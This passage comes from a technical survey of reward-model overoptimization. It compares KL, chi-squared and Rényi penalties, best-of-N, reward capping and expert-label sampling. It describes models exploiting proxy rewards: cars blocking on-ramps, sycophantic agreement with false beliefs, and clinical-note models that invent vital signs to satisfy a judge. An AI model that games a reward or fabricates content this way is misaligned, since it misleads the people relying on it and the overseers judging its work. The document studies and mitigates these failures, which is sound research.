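$$\mathrm{KL}=p\log\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{(p-\varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$$

When p is small but much larger than ε, these are roughly p log(p/ε) and p²/ε. Making the event a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9p to the first and multiplies the second by a thousand. For p = 0.01:

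| Reference probability ε | KL | χ² | log(1 + χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.078 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.082 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.15 | 100,000 | 11.5 |

The last row is the power-law construction of the previous section with a threshold of 1,000, which raised the mean error by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Any policy that achieves this rise must have a large χ². The rise in mean reward is the covariance of w and r under the reference, and the variance of w is χ², so the rise is at most σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. For this power law σ² is 0.75, so a rise of 15 requires a χ² of at least 300. The bound needs a finite variance, so it applies to many heavy-tailed rewards but not to those with a power-law tail that falls as 1/x² or more slowly.

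The optimal policy changes too. Maximizing the mean reward minus β times χ² gives the weights

$$w(y)=1+\frac{r(y)-\bar r}{2\beta}$$

where r̄ is the reference mean, provided that no weight is negative. For smaller β, the lowest-scoring responses get zero weight and the others still have weights that rise in a straight line with reward. In the three-response example, the KL optimum at β = 1 has a mean reward of 1.55 and gives A, B and C probabilities of 29%, 29% and 42%. The χ² optimum with the same mean reward gives them 10%, 57% and 33%. It gets more of its reward from B, which was already fairly common, and less from the rare C.

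Linear weights also make shifts in unmeasured attributes simpler to calculate. As long as no weight reaches zero, the mean of any attribute g shifts by exactly Cov(g, r)/(2β), which is half the weak-tilt approximation under KL. In the earlier example, jokes had zero covariance with reward, so they would stay at 10%.

True value V is one such attribute, so its mean rises by Cov(V, U)/(2β). Mild optimization with a χ² penalty therefore helps whenever the proxy U and V are positively correlated under the reference, even if the errors are heavy-tailed or depend on V. This no longer holds once β is small enough that many responses get zero probability.

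### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a bound that applies to any policy, optimal or not. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true value under the reference, σ_U and σ_V their standard deviations, and ΔU and ΔV the changes in their means. Then

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V}\ge\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This is because, when both quantities are measured in standard deviations from their reference means, the proxy equals ρ times the value plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with value. The remainder has standard deviation √(1 − ρ²), so the covariance bound above limits the rise in its mean to √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from value.

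For example, suppose the correlation ρ is 0.8. If a policy with a χ² of 1 raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations, true value must have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. A developer can check this without observing the true value of the new policy's responses, although estimating ρ requires true values for some reference responses.

However, the guarantee can stop being useful at a small KL divergence. For a KL tilt of a normally distributed proxy with the same correlation of 0.8, direct calculation gives a lower bound that falls to zero at about 0.9 nats. At the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, the proxy has gained 4.5 standard deviations, but χ² is about 485 million, so the proxy would have to gain more than 13,000 standard deviations for the bound to be positive. True value may well have improved in such a case, but the inequality doesn't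 guarantee it.

With one prompt and an unrestricted policy, a positive correlation ensures that an improving policy exists, because a slight linear reweighting always makes the bound positive. With many prompts, this guarantee fails because the correlation may come entirely from some prompts getting both better answers and higher scores than others. A policy can't change which prompts it gets, so it can't use such a correlation to improve.

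### Tests in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in four control problems and in an RLHF task where a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. In one control problem, a policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In another, self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

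In problems with many steps, a penalty can compare either the actions that two policies take in the same situation, as RLHF does, or their occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference in its actions, but its patients drift to glucose levels that the reference rarely produces. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response to each prompt.

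The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands, and the occupancy columns compare situations and actions together.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
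| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Small gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the RLHF task, using either penalty mattered far more than the choice between them. The χ² penalty did better than KL by 0.13, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for χ². In the glucose task, nearly all of the improvement came from comparing occupancy instead of actions, and χ² added little. The best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states visited, without the actions.

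These figures use the best coefficient for each penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because they had the true reward. They also found that χ² and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of coefficients, which is more useful in practice because a developer wouldn't have the true reward.

### Giving a reward model a heavy tail

None of these tests controlled how heavy the reward's tail was. Zhang and colleagues controlled it by distorting the reward. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 50,000 prompts, using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. The proxy reward came from a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. The gold reward came from one with 1.7 billion, which had been trained on much more data and was not used to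 train the Qwen model.

They standardized the proxy's mean and spread over the reference policy's outputs, then raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. With the 8th power, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. If the original scores are normal, the new ones have a heavy tail with θ = 0.25. The order of the responses doesn't change, so best-of-N would select the same ones as before, but exponential weights change greatly.

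To check the distortion, Zhang and colleagues report the sample average of exp(tr), which is the normalizer Z at λ = t. At t = −0.4, this average rises from 1.80 to 5.77 million for the 8th power and a KL-trained policy. Because a negative t gives the most weight to low scores, the increase reflects the lower tail, which reward optimization moves the policy away from. Their histograms show that the upper tail spreads as well.

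With a KL penalty at β = 1, the gold reward rose as the policy moved away from the reference and then collapsed, while the proxy generally kept rising. With the undistorted proxy, the two rewards did not separate in this way. The published curves cover up to 1,500 training steps, evaluated on 128 held-out prompts, but no table of gold rewards gives the size of the fall.

The alternative they tested was Rényi divergence, a family with an order α above 1:

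$$D_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[w(y)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL as α approaches 1. At order 2 it is log(1 + χ²), the last column of the earlier table, and higher orders give more weight to large ratios. For every whole-number order from 2 to 10, the gold reward rose and then leveled off without collapsing. Zhang and colleagues report the same contrast between KL and Rényi penalties in an adversarial test, where the policy learned to exploit weaknesses in a reward model.

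This is good evidence that a heavy-tailed proxy can defeat a KL penalty in a real training run, but weaker evidence that the form of the Rényi penalty is what helped. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 for every order, and for any given policy a higher-order divergence is at least as large as KL, so the higher orders also penalized more strongly. With the 8th power, a KL penalty at β = 1 barely constrains the policy, since the ideal formula multiplies the odds of a response with a score of 2 over one with a score of 0 by e²⁵⁶. Comparing the penalties, each at its own best β, would separate the effect of form from that of strength.

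Their theorem bounds the rise in mean reward by a term of order (D + constant)^(1/θ) for a policy that stays within a fixed Rényi budget D. Their experiment instead subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, which isn't equivalent for heavy tails. Best-of-N has a Rényi divergence of at most log N at every order, while its mean reward under a Weibull tail grows like (log N)^(1/θ). When θ is below 1, the mean reward eventually exceeds the penalty by an unlimited amount for any β, so the objective has no maximum. A penalty on χ² itself avoids this problem because the covariance bound limits the net gain to σ²/(4β) whenever the variance is finite.

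Even the fixed budget only prevents inflation of the proxy reward. The optimal policy under a Rényi budget gives each response a weight proportional to (r − t)^(1/(α−1)) above some threshold t, and zero below it. At order α = 10 the exponent is 1/9, so most responses above the threshold get nearly the same weight. This is close to the threshold selection in the previous section, so it can fail in the same way under heavy-tailed error.

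Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they left the scores undistorted and added heavy-tailed Weibull noise with mean zero. The gold reward again rose and leveled off, but they tested only Rényi penalties, so there is no KL result for comparison. The noise also differs from the reward error described in the theorems. If fresh noise is added each time a response is scored, the response's average reward doesn't change, and neither does the optimal policy. The experiment therefore tests whether training works despite noisy rewards.

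### Estimating the tail for each prompt

The best penalty may also differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes a method that samples N responses, estimates the tail of their scores and uses that estimate to choose the weights, without training the model.

They use "heavy" in a different sense. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, so they look at how many responses come close to the maximum, and they model the probability that a score is within u of 1 as

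$$P(1-r\le u)\approx u^{1/\kappa}$$

A large κ means a heavy tail here, with many responses scoring near the maximum. A tenth of all responses score above 0.99 when κ = 2, compared with one in ten thousand when κ = 0.5. In the earlier sense of a heavy tail, the dangerous case was a few rare responses with enormous scores, which cannot occur when scores are bounded.

The estimate of κ comes from applying the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − r), using about the √N highest scores. It then sets an order between 1 and 2:

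$$\alpha=1+\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\kappa_0},\qquad w(y)\propto\left[1+(\alpha-1)\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The constant κ₀ is the median estimate over all prompts, so a typical prompt gets an order of 1.5. The weights are exponential near order 1, as under a KL penalty, and linear at order 2, as under χ². The method thus puts more weight on the highest scores when they are scarce than when many scores are near the top.

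Hsu and colleagues justify this rule by comparing upper bounds on regret, the loss in true reward relative to the best possible policy. When high scores are scarce, exponential weights have the better bound because they are more likely to select the few excellent responses. When many responses have high scores, linear weights limit the damage from reward error. Upper bounds can be loose, so the method with the better bound may not have the lower regret.

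The experiments covered school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, with three reference models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models. The answers could be checked, so the true reward was correctness rather than another model's score. As N rose from 1 to 1,024, the accuracy of best-of-N typically rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Linear weights avoided the fall but stopped improving early. The adaptive method generally reached a higher peak accuracy than linear weights and maintained it.

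The adaptive method's advantage varied by setting. It beat every alternative on competition mathematics with Mistral-7B and one reward model, but it only matched best-of-N in one multiple-choice setting and behaved like the linear rule in one school-mathematics setting. On 500 open-ended prompts, where a separate reward model served as a proxy for true value, estimates of κ varied widely. A plot that pools scores from many prompts, like those for the two reward models in 2024, can't show such differences.

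Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the Hill estimate is noisy below about 50 samples and can be misleading when the scores have several separate peaks. A more basic limit is that κ describes only the proxy scores. The method therefore treats two reward models identically if they give the same distribution of scores, even if one model's high scores are accurate and the other's are inflated.

### Capping the reward

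A simpler remedy is to cap each response's reward, which removes the heavy tail. Whether this helps depends on what share of the responses that reach the cap are good rather than exploits.

Take the earlier case of a standard normal true value and a one-in-a-million exploit that adds 100 to the score. Under a cap, the strongest possible optimization picks at random among the reference responses that reach it. Direct calculation gives:

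| Cap | Share of exploits | Mean true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07% | 3.28 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 3% | 4.10 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 78% | 1.16 | 13.6 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 13.8 |

With no cap on the reward, a 10-nat budget raises the mean value by only 0.15. With a cap of 4, the mean value rises by 4.10 for about the same divergence, because responses that score 4 without an exploit are 32 times as common as exploits. With a cap of 5, responses that reach the cap without an exploit are less common than exploits, and most of the benefit disappears. A developer who doesn't know how common exploits are can't tell at which cap this happens, so a low cap is safer.

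A low cap does little harm if true value seldom far exceeds it. Kwa and colleagues cite Atari games, where researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, as an example where clipping need not be harmful. If value itself is heavy-tailed, the cap discards most of what the developer wants. Suppose the probability that value exceeds x is 1/x³ and the cap is 10. A response worth 1,000 then scores the same as one worth 10, and even the strongest optimization can't raise the mean value above 15. With no cap and no error, stronger optimization would keep raising the mean.

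## Experiments that compute the reweighted distribution from samples

The formula for the optimal policy uses only the reference policy and the reward, so an experimenter can estimate that policy without training anything. The experimenter draws S responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them, and gives response i the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(\lambda r_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{S}\exp(\lambda r_j)}$$

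The weighted average of any attribute over this pool estimates its average under the optimal policy. The same pool works for every λ. Because there is no training, a bad result must come from the reward or the limits of the pool rather than from incomplete optimization.

A pool of S responses can't represent a divergence above log S, which it reaches when one response has all the weight. For 8,192 responses the limit is 9.0 nats, and the estimates become noisy well below that. If rewards are normally distributed, the weighted pool is equivalent to about S exp(−2 KL) independent draws from the optimal policy. For 8,192 responses, that is about 150 draws at 2 nats and 3 at 4 nats.

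Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise but doesn't add responses that were never sampled, such as the one-in-a-million exploit discussed earlier. Without the exploit in the pool, the estimated true value would still be rising at a tilt strength where the real optimum consists almost entirely of exploits. These experiments can therefore test predictions about fairly common responses, but not about the far tail of the error.

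### How the gain grows with preference data

Aouad and colleagues used this design to measure how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They trained each proxy on M comparisons labeled by the gold model, with M between 600 and 300,000. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and scored every response with the gold model and the proxies.

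For each λ, they computed exactly, over the pool, the weighted average of the gold reward and the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights. For best-of-N, they averaged the winner's gold reward over subsets of the pool. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any λ or any N, as a gain over the reference policy.

This peak gain rose roughly linearly with √log M. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a linear fit accounts for. The noisy rows use labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them.

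| Proxy size (parameters) | Labels | R², best-of-N | R², tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

Tilting and best-of-N agree closely in every row. The evidence for growth in proportion to √log M is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fits almost as well with exact labels (R² = 0.990) and slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fits better. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, for which R² falls to 0.571 and 0.803 with the smallest proxy. Returns therefore diminish sharply whether growth follows log M or √log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

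Aouad and colleagues derived the square root from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. For a policy within K nats of the reference, they prove that

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from K is the √(2 KL) bound. The other limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. A policy cannot do better on average than the best suitable response among those 2M, and the best of n normal draws grows like √(2 log n). Under this model, a developer should raise the KL budget by as much as log M grows, so ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats.

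The good fit supports the formula more than the reasoning behind it. In the model, comparisons help with a new prompt only if some of the compared responses are also possible answers to it. In the experiment, both the new prompts and their responses were new, and the proxy scored the responses using what it had learned about text in general. The experiment also increased M only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. The peak is a best case, because finding it requires the gold reward.

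The pools also offer some evidence of how true value is distributed. On four prompts that Aouad and colleagues chose without looking at the rewards, the gold scores were skewed toward low values. Distributions skewed this way usually have a short upper tail.

### Best-of-N as a tilt of the rank

Let q(y) be the reward quantile of a response, meaning the share of reference responses that score no higher than y. All N draws score no higher than y with probability q(y)ᴺ. If no two responses tie, best-of-N therefore multiplies the probability of y by N q(y)ᴺ⁻¹. Shapira and colleagues use this to give best-of-N its own version of the covariance identity:

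$$\text{shift in }g=N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\;q^{N-1}\right)$$

The factor N plays the part of 1/Z, since the reference average of qᴺ⁻¹ is 1/N.

We can also write qᴺ⁻¹ as exp((N − 1) log q), so best-of-N is exactly an exponential tilt with log q as the reward and N − 1 as the tilt strength. The average of log q over winning responses is −1/N, so the average log ratio is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is the conventional formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N.

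A KL tilt depends on the size of the reward, while best-of-N depends only on its rank. Since log q is never above zero, best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely, however high its score. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference distribution, best-of-1,000 returns it at most 0.1% of the time. A tilt with λ = 1 returns it nearly always if the exploit adds 100 to the score. The limit of N protects a developer who uses best-of-N, but it also means that safe behavior under best-of-N is only weak evidence that a policy trained on the same reward will be safe.

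For normally distributed rewards, best-of-N raises the mean reward almost as much as the optimal tilt with the same divergence. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats and raises the mean by 1.77 standard deviations, compared with 1.92 for the optimal tilt. For N = 8,192, the gains are 3.80 and 4.00 standard deviations. This explains why the two columns in the table above are so similar.

The three-response example is far from normal, and the two methods give different distributions there. Best-of-8 gives A, B and C probabilities of 6%, 61% and 34%, with a mean reward of 1.62. The tilt with the same mean reward gives 28%, 28% and 45%. Best-of-8 almost eliminates A because it selects A only when all eight draws are A. Its KL divergence from the reference is 1.03 nats, compared with 0.75 for the tilt.

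The frequency of an unmeasured attribute can also reverse direction as N grows under best-of-N. For the analogies discussed earlier, of which one in ten was excellent and the rest were poor, the share of selected responses containing an analogy falls from 10% to 2.8% at N = 2. It rises back above 10% at N = 11 and reaches 63% at N = 100.

In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) analyze soft best-of-N, a method between the two. It draws N responses from the reference policy and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λr). At λ = 0, this is the same as drawing one response from the reference policy. It approaches best-of-N as λ grows with N fixed, and the optimal tilt as N grows with λ fixed. Picking one response from a weighted pool of 8,192 is soft best-of-N with N = 8,192, so the cap on how much any response can gain also applies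 to the pool experiments.

Aminian and colleagues measure the proxy's error X in a way that depends on the tilt strength:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\lambda X^2}\right]$$

This is close to the mean squared error when λ is small and selection is gentle, and it approaches the largest squared error of any response as λ grows and selection becomes harder. They report that softening the choice reduces the loss of true reward from optimizing a proxy, both in theory and in experiments, especially when the proxy is poor. Their analysis assumes bounded rewards. Best-of-Tails, described in the previous section, adapts the weights to each prompt instead of using one exponential rule for all prompts.

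### How reward models score agreement

The covariance identity predicts that sycophancy will grow under weak optimization wherever a reward model scores agreeing with a false belief above correcting it. To see how often reward models do this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added a user's doubtful opinion. In one version, the user suggests an answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". In another, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

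They generated 128 responses to each prompt, 64 with a system instruction to support the user's stance without correcting it and 64 with an instruction to put factual accuracy first. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer than when the user suggested an answer. Three open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters gave similar rates, so larger models did no better within that range.

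The fraction of prompts doesn't determine whether sycophancy rises overall, because a few prompts with large gaps can outweigh many with small ones. The effect of a weak tilt also depends on how often the model agrees without instruction, and the balanced design fixes agreement at half regardless of that rate. A few prompts don't involve a false belief. In one, the user suggests blue as the answer to "What is your favorite color?"

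A more serious problem is that the instructions may have changed the responses' style as well as their content. Responses written to support the user may be warmer or more confident, and reward models may score that style more highly. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but did not control for length or sentiment.

Their second experiment partly answers the objection. They divided the prompts by the sign of the measured gap, then ran best-of-N on responses that a different model gave without being told to agree or correct. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The gap measured on one model's instructed responses thus predicted the direction of change for another model's uninstructed responses. This is less obvious than if they had measured the gap on the second model's own responses, which would have made the direction under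 weak selection almost mathematically certain.

They also report that the second model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before. This fits the account but is a weaker test, because they used an existing PPO-trained release, which may have been trained on a different reward from the one they measured.

### Choosing which responses experts should label

A pool of ordinary responses can also mislead a developer who uses it to check a reward. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who can afford expert labels on a few responses, uses them to correct an automated judge, and then optimizes against the corrected judge. Five of the six researchers list an affiliation with Abridge AI, which makes software for writing clinical notes, one of the paper's two test cases.

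In the main example, a prompt has one good response with a true value of 0 and K bad responses with a true value of −1. The judge scores the good response 0 and each bad one γ > 0. The reference policy gives the bad responses a total probability of ε. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the judge's mean squared error under the reference is only 0.04, so it looks accurate. But a tilt with λ = 5 multiplies the odds of a bad response by 148, which raises its probability from 1% to 60%.

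If each label corrects the judge only on its own response, a developer who labels ordinary samples needs 2,929 draws on average to find all K = 10 bad responses. If every draw were a bad response, the average would be 29. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no sampling rule can succeed with fewer than K log K draws, up to a constant factor, and that ordinary sampling needs about 1/ε times as many.

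Their general result bounds the regret, which is how far the final policy falls short of the best achievable objective when true value V is the reward. Let R be the corrected score and ρ the distribution that supplies the responses to label. By the shortfall formula, the regret is β KL(π_R, π_V), where π_R and π_V are the optimal policies for R and V. Now let π_t be the optimal policy for the intermediate reward R + t(V − R), with t running from 0 to 1. Then

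$$\text{regret}=\lambda\int_0^1(1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(V-R)\,dt\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,C(\rho)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(V-R)$$

where C(ρ) is the largest value of π_t(y)/ρ(y) for any response and any t. The variance appears because adding the same error to every response does no harm. The factor C(ρ) is the cost of measuring the error on one distribution and optimizing on another. In the example before any correction, C is 60 for ordinary samples, since optimization makes each bad response 60 times as likely. The bound is then 5.9, while the actual regret is 1.02.

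The developer can't compute C because it depends on V. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that both V and R lie within a set of rewards close to the judge's. For each response, they take the highest probability it has under the optimal policy for any reward in the set, then rescale these probabilities to sum to one. The resulting distribution, which they call the envelope, has the smallest worst-case C of any sampling distribution, by a theorem of Shtarkov from data compression.

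To sample from the envelope, the developer first optimizes a policy against the uncorrected judge. Let s be the probability that this policy gives a response. The developer draws responses from the policy and keeps each one with probability

$$\frac{e^{-\lambda S}}{s+(1-s)\,e^{-\lambda\sigma(s)}},\qquad \sigma(s)=\min\left\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\;S\right\}$$

M is the largest standard deviation allowed for the correction to the judge, and S is the largest amount by which the corrections for two responses may differ. If λS = 3 and M is large enough not to matter, the rule keeps nearly all very rare responses and only 9.5% of draws of a response with s = 0.5. The kept sample therefore includes responses the judge overrates and some whose probability optimization has reduced almost to zero, which the judge may have underrated.

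Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually can't verify that the true reward is close to the judge's. This assumption is also least plausible where the method is most needed, because a judge that makes a very large error on a rare response is far from the true reward unless S is large.

The sycophancy test computes the tilt exactly. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answered 58 trivia questions after a user suggested a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. Because the researchers supplied the relevant fact, the model was wrong only 3.1% of the time before optimization. They deliberately instructed the judge to reward agreement with the user. The table shows the error rate after optimization.

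| λ | Uncorrected judge | 64 ordinary labels | 64 envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 37.7% | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| 8 | 89.5% | 87.3% | 47.3% |

With 256 labels at λ = 4, the error rate was 33.5% for ordinary samples and 2.1% for envelope samples. Labeling both answers to every question took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the reference policy. The λ = 8 row shows that a partial repair achieves little under strong optimization.

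The clinical test used DPO training, so it doesn't isolate the formula in the same way. A small model wrote notes from transcripts of medical visits, and a judge scored them for completeness. In one visit the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note recorded a blood pressure of 120/80 and figures for four other vital signs, all invented. The judge gave the note full marks. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for physicians and labeled eight notes per run, and another model used those labels to rewrite the judge's instructions.

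| After 128 updates | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Judge corrected with envelope notes | 0.658 | 1.0% |

The 95% interval for the quality difference between the two corrections runs from 0.049 to 0.150. Envelope labels prevented the harm, but the improvement over the untrained model was too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier version of the experiment, with different models and a single run, showed the same pattern. Optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised the rate of severe fabrication from 0.8% to 22.1%. The rate was 17.4% after correction with ordinary notes and 0.2% after correction with envelope notes.

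The problem was still partly visible in ordinary notes. In the main experiment, the instructions rewritten from them also discouraged invented vital signs, but the section's score was only reduced. Under the instructions rewritten from envelope notes, the section scored zero. Part of the difference was therefore the size of the penalty.

The clinical result also depends little on the envelope's particular weights. The scores ran from 0 to 1, so the corrections for two notes could differ by at most 2, but the researchers allowed S to be as high as 256 and adjusted it so that the sampler would keep about 80% of draws. This made the envelope nearly the same as the judge-optimized model. The simpler rule of labeling that model's notes directly, without the acceptance step, did at least as well. Its quality after 64 updates was 0.680, compared with 0.666 for the envelope, and 1 note in 192 had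 severe fabrications, compared with 4 for the envelope.

The weights mattered more when the judge's errors differed in size. In a simulation with four bad responses that the judge overrated by different amounts, the optimized policy gave the most overrated one nearly every time. Labeling the policy's samples corrected that error but not the other three, while labeling samples from the envelope revealed all four. But the envelope can't distinguish harmful rare responses from harmless ones before an expert labels them. Increasing the number of good responses in the simulation from 1 to 13 raised the number of labels needed to remove 90% of the regret from 16 to 64. A language model has far more harmless rare responses than that, so the method depends on corrections that generalize from a few labeled responses to many similar ones.

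## Experiments that train a policy against a KL penalty

Reweighting a pool of samples shows what perfect optimization of a reward would produce. A training run changes a network's parameters in small steps and stops at some point, so the trained policy can differ from the tilt. Experimenters compare the two indirectly, by checking which attributes change and how true value changes as the policy moves away from the reference.

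### Following a trait through training

Soubki and colleagues began with a policy small enough to list completely, with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Each response had a hidden quality level, and higher quality made a reward of 1 rather than 0 more likely. Some responses also had a trait that the reward ignored. The trait was more common among good responses in some runs and among bad ones in others. The researchers started from a uniform policy and ran 2,000 GRPO updates without a KL penalty. The policy came to produce the trait more often in the runs where it was more common among good responses, and less often in the other runs.

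After each update they calculated the covariance in the Price equation, defining fitness ω(y) as the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The sum of these covariances matched the observed change in the trait throughout training, as it must for any series of policies. They also estimated the change from sampled responses instead of the full list. With at least 64 samples per update, the final estimate was within 0.0052 of the true change. With fewer samples, the error was up to 0.024.

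The equation works even when the final policy isn't a tilt, because ω records what each update actually did. If every update multiplied each response's probability by exp(δr) and renormalized, the strengths would add up and the final policy would be a tilt. Real updates also depend on how probable a response already is and which responses were sampled. The covariances include these effects, but only because we calculate them after the update. Soubki and colleagues therefore call the method accounting, not forecasting. Forecasting would also require a rule for how the policy and its covariances change.

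They then trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic questions with four options. In all but one condition, each prompt included a user's suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates and no KL penalty. To measure sycophancy, they showed the model 512 other questions with wrong suggestions and recorded how much more often it chose a wrong option when the user suggested it.

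Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. The effect was near zero when suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time (25% is chance with four options) and when there were no suggestions. In every condition, the summed covariances were within 0.033 of the measured change, averaged over three runs.

This behavior contradicts the tilt formula. When the suggestion is wrong, copying it gets a reward of 0 and the correct answer gets 1, so the tilt for that question makes copying rarer at every β. Training instead made the network copy wrong suggestions more often, because the same parameters produce its answers to every question. Across all questions, copying gets an average reward equal to the suggestions' accuracy, and a small model that must answer within 16 tokens can probably learn to copy more easily than it can learn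 arithmetic.

A third experiment tracked features inside a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model while it trained on school mathematics, with a penalty coefficient of 0.02. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components. Before training, Soubki and colleagues chose the five features most positively correlated with correct answers, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. They updated only the layers above the one they measured, so a given text kept the same feature scores throughout training.

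Over 20 updates, features positively correlated with correctness generally rose, negatively correlated ones fell, and the others stayed near their starting levels. Estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. The directions of change are better evidence for the tilt formula than this close match, because the researchers measured the features' correlations with correctness before training. However, they pooled responses to 150 questions, so a feature could correlate with correctness just because it was common on easy questions. The starting correlation didn't determine the size of the change. The features mostly stopped changing after three to five updates, while accuracy on the training questions rose from 16% to 63% over the whole run.

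Updating every layer could change the feature scores of the same text. For the five positively correlated features, this effect averaged 55% of the size of the total change, compared with 2% for the negatively correlated ones. One feature fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates, even though the shift toward correct responses alone would have raised it by about 0.10. Both the fall and the opposing rise appeared again in fresh samples in all three runs. The tilt formula covers only the shift in probability between responses, so it can predict the wrong direction of change for an internal feature.

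### Gold reward rises and then falls

The best-known measurements of true value during optimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO, and separately applied best-of-N.

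As optimization continued, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the change in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain there is b times d. Larger proxies had a smaller b and almost the same a, so their peaks were higher and at larger d. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

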